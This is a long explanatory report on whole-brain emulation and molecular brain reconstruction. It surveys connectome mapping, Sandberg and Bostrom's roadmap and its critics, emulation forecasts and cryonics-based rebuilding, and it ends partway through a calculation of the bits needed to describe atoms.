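# Whole-Brain Emulation and Molecular Reconstruction: How Hard It Would Be to Map, Simulate, Edit or Rebuild a Brain

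## The four tasks and what each must deliver

Whole-brain emulation, informally called uploading, is a hypothetical technology for copying a particular brain into a computer. Engineers would preserve a person's brain, scan its structure in fine detail, and use the scan to build software that behaves as that brain would have. Nobody has yet done this for any animal. The idea belonged mostly to science fiction until Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, turned the discussions of a 2007 Oxford workshop into a technical roadmap. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field again in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, using the roadmap's definitions, and estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the goal.

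Someone might try to do four things with a person's brain. The first is to map it, which means recording every neuron and every connection between neurons. The second is to simulate it with a computer model that works the way the brain worked. The third is to edit the running model, say by removing a single memory, without changing the rest of the person. The fourth is to rebuild the brain, or the whole body, as living matter, molecule by molecule.

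Mapping, simulating, editing and rebuilding a brain need different inputs and different kinds of knowledge, and success at one does not guarantee success at the next. They may therefore not be stages of a single project, each a bit harder than the one before.

### The parts of a brain

A neuron is a cell specialised for signalling, which receives signals on branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own along a thin fibre called the axon. In mammals the signal is usually a spike, a brief pulse of voltage that happens in full or not at all. Human neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, often average between half a spike and four spikes a second at rest, and some fire much faster during a task. Spikes depend on ion channels, which are proteins in the cell's membrane that open and close to let electrically charged atoms through. Different neurons have different mixtures of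 channels, so the same input can make one neuron fire but not its neighbour.

A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. An arriving spike releases a neurotransmitter, a chemical that raises or lowers the second neuron's voltage. Synapses vary widely in strength, and their strength changes with experience, which is why neuroscientists look there for the physical traces of memory. Some neurons also share gap junctions, pores that pass current directly from cell to cell.

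Signals also travel outside this wiring. Neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine, change the way many neurons respond, and they can reach cells that have no synapse with the neuron that released them. The genome of the worm *C. elegans*, a standard laboratory animal about a millimetre long, encodes more than 300 neuropeptides. These small signalling molecules often act in the same way, over periods from seconds to hours.

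Glia are the brain's other main class of cell. Until the early 1990s, most biologists thought of them as housekeeping cells that fed neurons and removed waste. *A New Computational Model for Astrocytes* dates the change to 1999, when researchers introduced the term "tripartite synapse" for a synapse at which a glial cell also takes part in signalling. The human brain has about 84 billion non-neuronal cells, most of them glia, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*. That is roughly half of all its cells, so it matters a great deal whether a model can leave glia out.

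| Animal | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | about 5,000 chemical synapses |
| Fruit fly (adult female brain) | 139,255 | about 130 million |
| Mouse | 63–70 million | about 89 billion in the neocortex alone |
| Human | about 86 billion | 100–1,000 trillion |

The worm and human figures, and the mouse's neuron count, come from Zanichelli and colleagues. The fly figures come from *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024). *A null model of the mouse whole-neocortex micro-connectome* estimates the mouse's synapses by multiplying a measured synapse density by the volume of the neocortex. The neocortex holds only about an eighth of the mouse's neurons, so the total for the whole brain must be higher.

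The human neuron count is less certain than it looks. Goriely (2024) notes in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that the study behind it used only four brains, all male, so the true male average could lie anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women, using the same counting method, gives a range of 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has explained the gap. This uncertainty hardly matters for judging feasibility, because a human brain still has something like 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's.

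### Copying the workings or copying the behaviour

This report relies on Sandberg and Bostrom's distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation matches a system's outward behaviour by any means, while an emulation does so by reproducing the internal processes that cause it, at a chosen level of detail.

They also give a stricter version. Describe the original system by its state *x* at time *t*, a rule *f* that updates the state given an input *I*, and a rule *g* that turns the state into an output *O*:

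x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system has its own state *X* and its own rules *F* and *G*. It simulates the original if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the original if *F* is also the same rule as *f*, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of states. The relabelling lets a number in a computer's memory stand for a voltage across a membrane.

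Sandberg and Bostrom point out that no model of a brain could track the original forever. Even a three-neuron circuit can be chaotic, and in a chaotic system tiny differences in the starting state grow until the two histories have nothing in common. They therefore ask only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. People think coherently despite that noise, so such a model would produce a future that the original brain could have had. That seems the right standard, since a person who slept badly is still the same sort of person, and an upload doesn't need to predict every slip of the tongue its original would have made.

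Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. Such a model can learn the author's style and opinions well enough to write convincing new entries. But a diary contains far less information than the brain that wrote it, and a great many different brains could have produced the same pages. Ask the model about a childhood event that the diary never mentions and it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that there wasn't one. Max Schons, the project lead for the 2025 survey, told the Allen Institute in May 2026 that large language models are "brain simulators" in a sense, since they replicate some human behaviour with a different architecture. (In a phrase like "simulating a brain", the word has only its everyday meaning of running a model.)

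Answering familiar questions well is therefore weak evidence that a model is an emulation. It is better to test the model in new situations, and with interventions such as silencing the same neuron in both the model and the animal.

Zanichelli and colleagues add two thresholds. The first, which they call a "minimal brain emulation", sets requirements for features such as the accuracy of the wiring, the variety of cell types, and how connections change over time. A model that meets these requirements is only a candidate, and how closely it matches a real brain is measured separately. The second threshold reserves the term "whole brain", which researchers have used loosely, for models that include at least 90% of the neurons in the animal's brain. A 2024 model of the fly by Philip Shiu and colleagues, with more than 127,000 neurons, passes that test. But it is still far from reproducing how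 the brain works, because it leaves out gap junctions and almost all neuromodulation, and its neurons stay silent until something stimulates them.

### Eleven levels of detail

The definition of emulation says "at some chosen level of detail" but doesn't specify the level. John Fiala, a participant in the 2007 workshop, proposed a scale of levels, which Sandberg and Bostrom adapted. From level 4 to level 10, each level includes everything in the level before it.

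| Level | Name | What the model contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | High-level information and its processing, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Regions as functional modules, and the links between them |
| 3 | Analog network population model | Groups of neurons, their connections and their average activity |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Adds firing properties, firing states and changing synapses |
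| 5 | Electrophysiology | Adds ion channels, ion concentrations, currents, voltages and modulation |
| 6 | Metabolome | Adds concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters |
| 7 | Proteome | Adds concentrations of proteins and levels of gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | Adds how proteins fit together into larger units |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Adds where those units sit, and the cell's internal geometry |
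| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | Adds the positions of individual molecules |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions within and between molecules |

Two common kinds of model are at levels 4 and 5. A point neuron model (level 4) treats the whole cell as one unit that adds up its inputs and fires. A compartment model (level 5) divides each neuron into many segments, each with its own voltage and ion channels. Most of the workshop's participants expected emulation to require detail between levels 4 and 6.

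At level 1, the top of the table, the data are few but very complicated, because they describe the content of mental processes, which nobody knows how to write down. At level 10 the data are simple facts about which molecule is where, but there are so many that they require far more storage and computing power. The physics of molecules is much better understood than the function of a brain region, so a modeller who doesn't understand how the brain works can in principle make up for it with measurement and computing power.

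How much detail a brain emulation needs depends on scale separation, which means that events at a larger scale can be predicted without tracking everything at the smaller one. Computers have it, so an emulator of an old games console can reproduce the logic operations and ignore the electric currents in the chips. Physicists can likewise predict how a laser's light grows and decays without following each atom. Turbulent fluids lack scale separation, so predicting the large swirls means simulating the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has scale separation somewhere between the atom and the whole organ, and they accept that emulation would be infeasible if it doesn't.

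Sandberg and Bostrom's evidence on this is thin. *The Human Connectome* (2005), an early proposal for a map of human brain connections, argued that tracing every synapse was "technically impossible" and perhaps unnecessary, because nobody had shown that changing a single cell or synapse has large effects on the mind. They cite a 2008 experiment that points the other way, in which stimulating individual neurons could influence a sensory decision. That result counts against any model coarse enough to average neurons together, at least for decisions like the one tested. It doesn't count against level 4, because a spiking model includes each neuron and would only need to get its firing right.

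### The roadmap's success criteria

Sandberg and Bostrom rank the achievements in levels, the lowest of which has two parts. The "parts list" (1a) is an inventory of every kind of object in the brain at some size scale, with its properties and interactions. The "complete scan" (1b) is a high-resolution, three-dimensional image of a whole brain. Combining the two gives a "brain database" (2), in which every object in the scan has a matching object in the model. Sandberg and Bostrom do not count any of these as an emulation, because none of them is a running simulation.

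A "functional brain emulation" (3) runs and produces basic activity of the right kind, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. A "species generic brain emulation" (4) shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn anything a human can, but need not resemble anybody in particular. An "individual brain emulation" (5) has activity closer to that of the original brain than to that of any other brain, and keeps most of the original's memories and skills. The owner of an emulated pet should be able to recognise it.

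Individual brains differ widely from a generic one even in very simple animals. Zanichelli and colleagues report that two worms of the same age and sex can differ in as many as 40 to 50% of their synaptic connections. Criterion 5 requires a copy to be "closer to this brain than to any other", but a rather poor copy could meet that standard if it resembled every other brain even less. The clause about memories and skills is the stricter test, though it requires only "most" of them, so a copy could pass without many of the person's own memories.

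The three criteria above these are whether the emulation could fill the person's social role, whether it would be conscious, and whether it would be the same person. Sandberg and Bostrom list them for completeness but set them aside, and Zanichelli and colleagues also leave out consciousness and the preservation of personality. Whether a copy would be conscious or the same person remains an open question, but one can compare the difficulty of the four tasks without answering it.

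### Inputs, outputs and tests

Mapping starts with a dead brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph the sections, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from image to image, and people correct its mistakes, a step called proofreading. The result is a connectome, a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Mapping succeeds if the connectome is complete and accurate for that individual. In the roadmap's terms, this covers the scan and part of the database.

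Completeness is a matter of degree. Dorkenwald and colleagues' map of the female fly brain places 54.5 million of the brain's roughly 130 million synapses between reconstructed neurons, and they still reasonably call it a connectome. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, September 2026) presents the largest map to date by number of neurons. It covers a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections. Januszewski and Jain, who worked on that map at Google, write in *A connectomics milestone* (2026) that mapping the human brain's neurons is "not yet possible".

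To run the brain, the modeller needs the map and also has to know how strongly each synapse acts, how each neuron responds to its inputs, and the rules by which all of this changes from moment to moment. Electron microscope images show little of this extra information directly. The model also needs at least a rough body and some surroundings, since a brain with no input and nothing to control would not behave normally. The output is activity and behaviour, and the target is criterion 5. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest testing this in animals by training a snail or an insect before scanning it, then checking whether the emulation still shows the trained response. The test would distinguish an emulation of that particular animal from a general model of its species.

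Editing starts with a working emulation and a description of the desired change, such as removing a fear of dogs without removing the knowledge of what a dog is. It must deliver a second emulation that differs from the first only in that respect. Testing whether the fear has gone takes an afternoon, but checking that nothing else has changed is much harder, because it means comparing everything else the person remembers, wants and can do.

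The roadmap has no criterion for editing. It also rests on the hypothesis that emulation needs only the brain's parts and the local rules for updating them, with hardly any understanding of what the parts are for. That hypothesis gives an editor little help, because someone could emulate a brain without knowing where its fear of dogs is stored. An editor has to find the engram, the physical trace of that memory, and work out what else depends on the same synapses.

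Rebuilding begins with a molecular scan, a hypothetical record of the type, position and orientation of every molecule in the tissue. A machine that nobody has designed would then assemble matching molecules into a living brain or body. The copy must be alive and stay alive, and, like an emulation, it must have the original's memories and skills. Sandberg and Bostrom mention the idea only in passing. They write that a one-to-one material copy would appear to meet all their criteria, except possibly personal identity, though they think that much detail is probably excessive. A rebuilt brain needs no model of the neuron, because its neurons are real and physics determines how they change, but the builder has to put everything in the right place.

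### Missing knowledge and missing capacity

Some obstacles come from missing knowledge, and others from a shortage of machines, money or trained people to do what is already understood. A rough way to tell them apart is to ask whether spending a hundred times the budget on more of today's equipment would remove the obstacle.

Imaging a mouse brain is mostly a matter of having enough microscopes and would require no new discoveries about mice. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that 40 to 50 of the 91-beam electron microscopes now in use, running in parallel, could image a mouse brain in about five years. Mapping costs also tend to fall. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing one neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm project and about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish.

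Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, by contrast, "a basic science question", and a larger microscope budget would not answer it. Nor would it settle which biological details a faithful emulation has to include, a question that Zanichelli and colleagues describe as central and unresolved. Money does help with such questions, but less predictably. Sandberg and Bostrom expected extra funding to scale up scanning and computing fairly easily, but to do much less to fill gaps in the understanding of the brain. They also noted that if investors wait until the basic problems are solved, their money will go into enlarging demonstrations that already work, too late to speed up the slower basic research.

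The two kinds of obstacle are not always easy to separate. No one can yet record every neuron in a living mouse at once, because brain tissue scatters light and microscopes can pick out single cells only in the outer millimetre or so. More microscopes or more knowledge of neurons would not solve this. It would take a new kind of instrument, and until someone invents one, modellers of the mouse brain will have to infer from dead tissue what most of its neurons did in life.

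## Two views of what emulation requires

Researchers disagree about how much dead brain tissue can show about what its neurons did in life. Sandberg and Bostrom, and the neuroscientists Randal Koene and Kenneth Hayworth, hold that a complete record of a brain's parts and their local rules would be enough to copy it, so most of the work would be scanning and computing. The neuroscientist Kenneth Miller, the biologist P. Z. Myers and the neuroengineer Ed Boyden argue, for different reasons, that a map of the wiring leaves out much of what makes a brain work.

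### Copying a brain without understanding it

Sandberg and Bostrom base this view on a distinction between knowing how a piece of cortex responds to signals, which emulation requires, and knowing what its arrangement is for, which it doesn't. Their example is a theory that synchronised waves of firing bind separate ideas or perceptions together. If the theory is right, and the waves arise from the properties of neurons and their networks, then a correct model of those properties would produce the waves without anyone on the project needing to know the theory.

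They qualify the argument, writing that "brain emulation cannot be achieved without some functional understanding" because researchers must know which data to collect and what a healthy result looks like. But they consider the goal well defined and apparently reachable by extending the technology of 2008.

Hayworth is president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, which promotes research into preserving brains after death. In 2015, in *Ken Hayworth's personal response to MIT Technology Review article*, he answered an article by Michael Hendricks, who studies the worm *C. elegans*. Hendricks had argued that a map of connections cannot be enough, since biologists had had the worm's map for 30 years and still could not simulate the animal. Hayworth replied that worm models fail because nobody has measured how the worm's neurons and synapses behave. The case for uploading assumes that decades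 of "side" experiments will supply that knowledge for each type of cell, so the scan of a particular brain only has to show what is unique to that brain.

Hayworth's best evidence comes from the retina. Physiologists know its cell types well, and he argues that wiring alone would show whether a given output cell responds to light or to darkness at the centre of its patch of the visual field. He also compares the brain to a trained artificial neural network, which would still recognise objects if someone copied its connection weights, somewhat imprecisely, to another machine. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because each unit in an artificial network follows a simple rule that its designers chose, while researchers have yet to find out the rules in a brain.

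Koene took part in the 2007 Oxford workshop and founded Carboncopies, a non-profit that works towards emulation. In an interview with Muehlhauser for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, around 2014, he guessed that emulators would mostly need to reproduce the timing and pattern of spikes. Spikes carry sensory input and drive the muscles, and small differences in their timing strengthen synapses, which is how the brain stores long-term memories. A model that reproduced the spikes accurately might therefore capture everything a person could notice about themselves. Koene, who called all this "strictly a hunch", also thought modellers would need more detail in some places, for instance to distinguish types of synaptic receptor.

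### The roadmap's assumptions

Sandberg and Bostrom listed the assumptions behind their proposal so that it would be open to refutation. Two are philosophical and mainly concern whether a copy would have a mind. The other six concern whether anyone could build a copy.

| Assumption | What it claims | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Computability | A program can reproduce brain activity, or at least every part of it that affects behaviour | A mismatch with real behaviour that persists however much detail modellers add |
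| No need for whole-system understanding | Knowing the parts and their interactions is enough | A circuit whose parts researchers have measured fully, but whose assembled model still behaves wrongly |
| Scale separation | At some scale between the atom and the whole brain, finer detail stops mattering | Small-scale events that change behaviour in ways no coarser model can summarise |
| Component tractability | Researchers can understand the smallest modelled parts well enough to simulate them | Synapses or neurons that stay unpredictable after exhaustive measurement, beyond the brain's ordinary noise |
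| Simulation tractability | Engineers can build a computer able to run the model | Proof that a faithful model needs more computing power than any practical machine could supply |
| Brain-centredness | The model needs the brain and some of the body, but not all of it | An emulation that misbehaves until modellers add the rest of the body |

Scale separation is the only assumption for which Sandberg and Bostrom explicitly say what result would refute it. The other entries in the last column follow from how they word each assumption.

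Some of these assumptions would be hard to refute. Any finite recording of a brain can be matched by some program, so a persistent mismatch between a model and a brain could never prove that brains are uncomputable. Researchers would first suspect that the model was missing something, usually with good reason. They would suspect the same of a circuit model that gave wrong results although its parts seemed correct. Component tractability is easier to test, because an experimenter can isolate a neuron, measure it at length and see whether a model predicts what the neuron does next.

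The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis argues that no computer could emulate a brain, because the most important features of consciousness result from "unpredictable, nonlinear interactions among billions of cells". Koene replied that Nicolelis had no evidence for this. A system can also be nonlinear and unpredictable but still computable, as the weather is, and an emulation doesn't have to predict its original's exact future. Koene added that the brain makes itself more predictable by firing spikes in bursts and spreading a signal over redundant groups of cells, which should make it easier to copy.

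Koene accepted most of the list but thought it odd to include brain-centredness. He argued that modellers choose where to draw the boundary of the emulated system and can add simulated legs or eyes if they need them.

At the workshop, Sandberg and Bostrom informally polled participants on how much detail emulation would need. Most chose levels 4 to 6, though two were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought early emulations might need elements from levels 8 and 9, where a model tracks protein complexes, but expected mature versions to need only levels 4 and 5. Fiala, who devised the scale, thought level 4 was the minimum for capturing what is specific to an individual. He expected a model would probably need level 6 or deeper to include everything ion channels, signalling molecules inside the cell and chance events at synapses contribute to computation.

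The roadmap names thirteen workshop participants, several of them philosophers or nanotechnologists, so the poll records what a small, interested group expected in 2007. Even so, the group's consensus set the roadmap's scanning target, a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.

### What a map leaves out

Miller, a theoretical neuroscientist at Columbia University, made the best-known case against uploading in *The New York Times* in 2015. *We'll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation* (Myers, 2015) quotes much of it and adds other objections.

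Miller began with scale. The best map at the time covered a speck of tissue with 1,700 synapses, and the human brain has more than a hundred billion times as many. His "wild guess" was that mapping a human connectome would take centuries. This part of his argument has aged the most, because the 2026 map of the male fly's nervous system has about 70,000 times as many synaptic connections as the speck. The human brain still has about a million times as many as the fly map.

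His other argument, that the strength of a synapse keeps changing, has lasted better. A connectome might give each synapse's average strength, but each arriving signal alters the real strength, often sharply, over thousandths of a second to tens of seconds. Over minutes to years, learning changes both the strength and the pattern of those quick alterations, and the details differ between synapses. Miller compared a model with fixed strengths to a description of air traffic that gave only the average number of flights between each pair of airports.

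He then suggested why synapses might need such complicated machinery, with more than 1,000 different proteins in each. A brain whose synapses change easily will overwrite old memories, while one whose synapses resist change will struggle to form new ones. According to the theories Miller favoured, each synapse avoids this problem by keeping a record of its past activity, which determines how readily it changes later. A copy without those records might talk normally at first, but later lose its old memories or be unable to learn.

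The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Why Brain Emulation is Coming Sooner Than Many Think* answered that modellers had already moved beyond fixed strengths. It cited the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a piece of rat cortex, whose models include hundreds of features of each neuron. The foundation saw no reason later models could not add hormones, neuromodulators and changing synapses if these proved necessary. It also argued that the brain is unlikely to depend on individual molecules because it is noisy and highly redundant.

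The point about noise is a good argument against the most extreme demands for detail, but the point about richer models doesn't answer Miller's objection. Modellers can easily write an equation in which a synapse's strength varies. They still have to find the right values for each of the hundred trillion or more synapses in one person's brain.

Miller did not think every molecule mattered. In a passage that Hot Air's *Will you ever be able to upload your brain?* (2015) reprinted, he allowed that with enough structure "the rest might be self-correcting", though he still expected emulation to need an "extraordinarily deep level of detail". He saw no reason in principle why somebody could not do it one day. He estimated that it might take "thousands or even millions of years", which the foundation quoted with some disbelief.

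Myers went further, stressing that an upload has to be a copy of one particular person, and that a machine of equal complexity with the wrong connections would be worthless to that person. He also argued that the state of a mind depends on the arrangement of molecules and on ion concentrations in tiny compartments, which change constantly. Copying it would require freezing the brain in an instant, recording every molecule, building the copy while holding it still, and starting everything at once, which Myers thought physical limits ruled out.

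The psychologist Gary Marcus had replied to Miller that complexity means little unless compared with the pace of progress, and estimated that uploading would take "a century or two at most". Myers answered with the example of the genome. Sequencing machines now read billions of DNA letters cheaply, but explaining how those letters produce a cell is a separate problem that faster sequencing has not solved.

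That answer is strong, and it applies to any plan that relies on scanning alone. The demand for an instantaneous freeze is much less convincing, because everyone's molecules move overnight and people still wake up with their memories. When a reader made a similar point, Myers conceded that a copy might tolerate some error, perhaps a tenth of a micron in the position of a synaptic terminal, but he gave no evidence for the figure. He expected even a copy that accurate to resemble someone who had just survived a severe electric shock and a fall from a building.

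Boyden is harder to assign to either view. His laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology develops tools for imaging and controlling brains. In a talk for the website Edge, Boyden (2016) described one way forward as "simply to go get the data", and noted that many people want a concept of how the brain computes first. In *Ed Boyden on Minding your Brain*, an interview with Cowen, he said neuroscientists lack the detailed knowledge to build predictive models of how people form emotions or make decisions. He and the neuroscientist Konrad Kording have since proposed a programme in The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*. Starting with the worm, it would map molecules as well as wiring, and observe and control the activity of whole brains.

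Like Sandberg and Bostrom, Boyden is therefore willing to proceed without a theory of the mind, but he would collect several kinds of data that a wiring diagram lacks. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Davy Deng, a doctoral student in Boyden's laboratory, concludes from the failed attempts to emulate the worm, as Hendricks did, that a wiring diagram does not hold enough information to simulate a brain.

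The 2025 survey of the field takes a view close to Boyden's. Its short companion, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, identifies the main barrier as a shortage of good experimental data rather than hardware or algorithms. Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*, supports this by pointing out that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons, while the worm has only 300. If computing power were the obstacle, someone could have built a good digital worm decades ago.

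Modellers lack several kinds of data. A single detailed neuron model can have 50,000 adjustable numbers, and many different settings may reproduce the same recording. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want experiments that stimulate or silence chosen neurons, since models that produce the same ordinary activity may predict different responses to these interventions. They also report that researchers very rarely have both the wiring and the activity of the same animal. These gaps support Miller's complaint about wiring diagrams. But Zanichelli and colleagues mostly ask for measurements, which fits Sandberg and Bostrom's picture better than it fits a demand for a theory of how the brain thinks.

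### Scanning and functionalization

Emulating a particular brain involves two jobs, scanning and functionalization. Scanning means reading the state of that brain, including its neurons, its connections and whatever marks its experiences have left. Functionalization means finding the rules by which neurons compute and change. Both are needed, because even a perfect scan would not show how the brain's state changes over time, and the rules alone could produce at most a generic brain.

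Engineers would have to scan each person's brain separately, but they might need to discover the rules only once. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* describes the hopeful version, in which researchers list all the types of neuron, model each type and assume that the model holds for every neuron of that type in every normal brain. Electrical engineers treat resistors the same way.

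Hayworth and Hendricks agreed on most of this. Hendricks replied under the rebuttal that simulating the worm is possible in principle, and that his point was only that the connectome is not enough. Hayworth had already said that decades of other experiments would have to supplement it. Robert McIntyre, who develops methods of brain preservation, suggested in the same discussion that they were using "connectome" differently. Hendricks meant a diagram of dots and lines, while Hayworth meant everything an expert could infer from detailed electron microscope images, including each neuron's type and the chemistry that goes with that type.

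They still disagreed about whether those images would show everything that matters. Hendricks gave the example of worms that learn to avoid a taste when one form of the insulin receptor moves to a particular set of synapses. He knew of no evidence that the synapses change shape, though nobody had yet checked with an electron microscope. If they don't, the scan would miss the memory, and general knowledge about worms wouldn't tell an observer whether this worm had learnt to avoid the taste. A scan that also labelled the receptor would capture the memory, so the example counts against using electron microscopy alone but not against emulation itself.

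Miller's objection can be divided the same way. Experimenters can study the rules for how synapses of a given type change from moment to moment in any suitable tissue, but the scan has to record the current condition of each synapse in the particular brain. The dispute is then about how much synapses that look alike under the microscope differ in behavior, which experiments can measure.

Koene's main criticism of the 2008 roadmap was that it concentrated on scanning and hardly addressed functionalization, which he calls system identification. An engineer draws a box around a piece of tissue, decides which signals going in and out matter, and fits a function that turns one into the other. Koene's model for this is the work of Ted Berger, who built experimental prostheses for the hippocampus, a region essential for forming new memories. Berger used a Volterra expansion, which in its general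 form is

y(t) = k₀ + Σ k₁(a) x(t−a) + ΣΣ k₂(a,b) x(t−a) x(t−b) + …

Here *x* is the input, *y* is the output, and the sums run over past moments *a* and *b*. The *k₁* terms give the effect of each earlier input on its own, and the *k₂* terms give the extra effect of pairs of inputs, such as two spikes in quick succession. Fitting the *k* values requires recordings of living tissue but no knowledge of its internal mechanisms.

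The definitions Sandberg and Bostrom use limit that advantage. Under them, a box that gives the right output by any convenient formula is a simulation of the tissue it replaces. A whole brain assembled from such boxes would count as an emulation only if each box were small, perhaps a neuron or less, so that the signals passing between boxes reproduced the brain's inner workings. Smaller boxes require more recordings, so Koene wanted brain activity mapping to catch up with connectomics.

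### Forecasts

In *The prospects of whole brain emulation within the next half-century*, Eth, Foust and Whale (2013) asked whether emulation could arrive by 2063. They named four technologies it would need: scanning the brain, translating the scan into a model, running the model, and simulating a body and surroundings.

A year later Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to put dates on the process. A Monte Carlo model runs many times with randomly chosen inputs and counts the outcomes. In each of 100,000 runs, Sandberg's program drew a required level of detail, centred on detailed electrophysiology, and a computing budget between a million and a billion dollars. It took the date of sufficient hardware from a curve fitted to past computer prices. Large-scale research on scanning began at some point in the following 30 years and took about a decade. For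 the neuroscience needed to turn a scan into a working model, Sandberg used a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years. Emulation arrived when the slowest of the three was ready:

T(emulation) = max(T(hardware), T(scanning), T(neuroscience))

Among the runs that succeeded, the median date was 2064, and half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of these runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. The probability of emulation before 2040 was 2.4%. In a fifth of all runs, computers never became powerful enough. Sandberg judged that a model needing more than about 10²⁷ million instructions per second, roughly level 7 on the scale of detail, would probably never be feasible.

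The ranking of the obstacles is sensitive to the inputs. When Sandberg replaced the computer price data with an older set, neuroscience became the most common cause of delay, at 51%, and hardware fell to 32%. He warned that the results largely combined his own guesses, and doubted that anyone could estimate progress on an open-ended problem like interpreting a scan. He also assumed that the problem has a solution, so his results cannot settle the argument with Miller or Myers, who doubt that it does, or at least that anyone will find one soon.

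Sandberg's more durable observation is that the amount of warning depends on whether hardware or neuroscience is ready last. If hardware is last, the public will see emulated insects and mice long before an emulated person. If neuroscience is last, a breakthrough could come after decades of apparent failure, when computers are already cheap enough to run many copies of an emulation.

At about the same time, Koene guessed that a first draft of an emulated fly was at least 15 to 17 years away, provided that recording of brain activity improved as quickly as wiring maps had. That would put it around 2030. Schons now expects an accurate model of a fly, or of some other animal with fewer than a million neurons, between 2029 and 2034, for something like $100 million. If that works, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a first human emulation in the late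 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. He writes that the costs could easily be ten times higher and that the first human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later, possibly as late as the end of the century.

The date for human brain emulation depends on a method that nobody has shown to work. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, estimates that recording every neuron in a living mouse is decades away, and that doing so in a human would take centuries, if it is possible at all. To model large brains, researchers would therefore have to train software on small tissue samples with both activity and structure recorded, then use it to predict activity everywhere else from structure alone. He thinks this is the most promising route, but says it might fail entirely.

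Schons doubts that advances in artificial intelligence will shorten the schedule much, because the slow steps involve handling tissue and depend on chemistry. That argument is stronger for scanning than for modelling, where better software might speed up the fitting of millions of parameters to scarce data.

His dates are also for a generic human brain. He expects early models to match no particular person, because they will have to pool data from many people to cover everything. He gives no date for an emulation that keeps one person's memories and personality, which he considers more speculative still.

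## The case for rebuilding a person molecule by molecule

Most of the dispute over emulation concerns copies that would run on computers, but a smaller group of writers on cryonics and nanotechnology has worked out a plan for rebuilding the brain itself from a molecular scan. Cryonics is the practice of storing people at very low temperatures after legal death, in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Its supporters have a practical reason to consider rebuilding, because current preservation methods damage the brain and reviving someone would require repairing that damage.

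The plan depends on the assembler, a machine that exists only in proposals by the engineer Eric Drexler and others who followed him. It would resemble an industrial robot with arms about 100 nanometres long, and would hold reactive molecules and join them at chosen points. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle applied the idea to frozen brains in the magazine *Cryonics* in 1989 and published a revised version there in 1994. Robert Freitas, who writes about medical uses of nanotechnology, wrote the longest treatment, the 700-page *Cryostasis Revival*. His summary of it accompanies a 2022 essay by the cryobiologist Gregory Fahy, *Foreword to Cryostasis Revival*.

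### The most a scan could find

Merkle (2018), in *Revival of Alcor Patients*, argues that a molecular scan, which he extends to individual atoms, is the surest starting point because it would capture everything in the tissue. (Alcor is an American cryonics organisation.) If engineers could not restore a person's memories and personality from such a scan, the preserved brain no longer held enough information, and no other method would have done better.

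A complete molecular record of the tissue would, almost by definition, contain everything anyone could recover from it. The exceptions are small. Merkle notes that the electric charge of some atoms might need a separate record, and letters or photographs could fill gaps that no scan can. But the completeness of a molecular record doesn't show that a less detailed one would fail, or that anyone could carry out the scan.

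Merkle also argues that scanning a frozen brain allows more time to repair it. A doctor who tried to repair the brain by biological means would first have to warm it. Ruptured membranes would then let the contents of cells mix, and damaged molecules would keep decaying during the repairs. Software can spend years working on a scan because the data doesn't decay.

Both arguments rely on an unusual definition of death. Merkle's page *Information-Theoretic Death* counts a person as dead only when damage to the brain structures that encode memory and personality has made them impossible to recover, even in principle. A computer that falls from a seventh-floor window stops working, but a technician could still recover its files from the magnetic pattern on the disk. Nothing could be recovered from a cremated brain. Doctors' criteria for death depend on what medicine can currently reverse, so they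 change as medicine improves, whereas Merkle's should change only if the understanding of physical law does.

Merkle's criterion assumes that a particular brain defines a mind, that a brain obeys physical law, and that a finite number of bits can describe any object of limited size. The first premise is part of the open question of personal identity, but someone who rejects it can still use the criterion to ask what a scan could recover. The criterion would also change how people describe some real cases. In 1989 Thomas Donaldson, who had brain cancer, asked the California courts to let physicians hasten his death so that he could preserve his brain before it deteriorated further. *Cryonics, euthanasia, and the doctrine of double effect* concludes that, for anyone who accepts Merkle's criterion, this would have been "cryocide" and not euthanasia.

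### Counting the bits

Merkle first counts the bits needed to describe one atom. A brain is about 0.1 metres across. Telling which chemical an atom belongs to and which bonds it has formed requires knowing its position to within about 0.01 nanometres, or one part in ten billion of the brain's width. Since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion, each coordinate takes about 33 bits and all three take about 99. A few more bits identify the element, for a total of slightly over 100 bits per atom.

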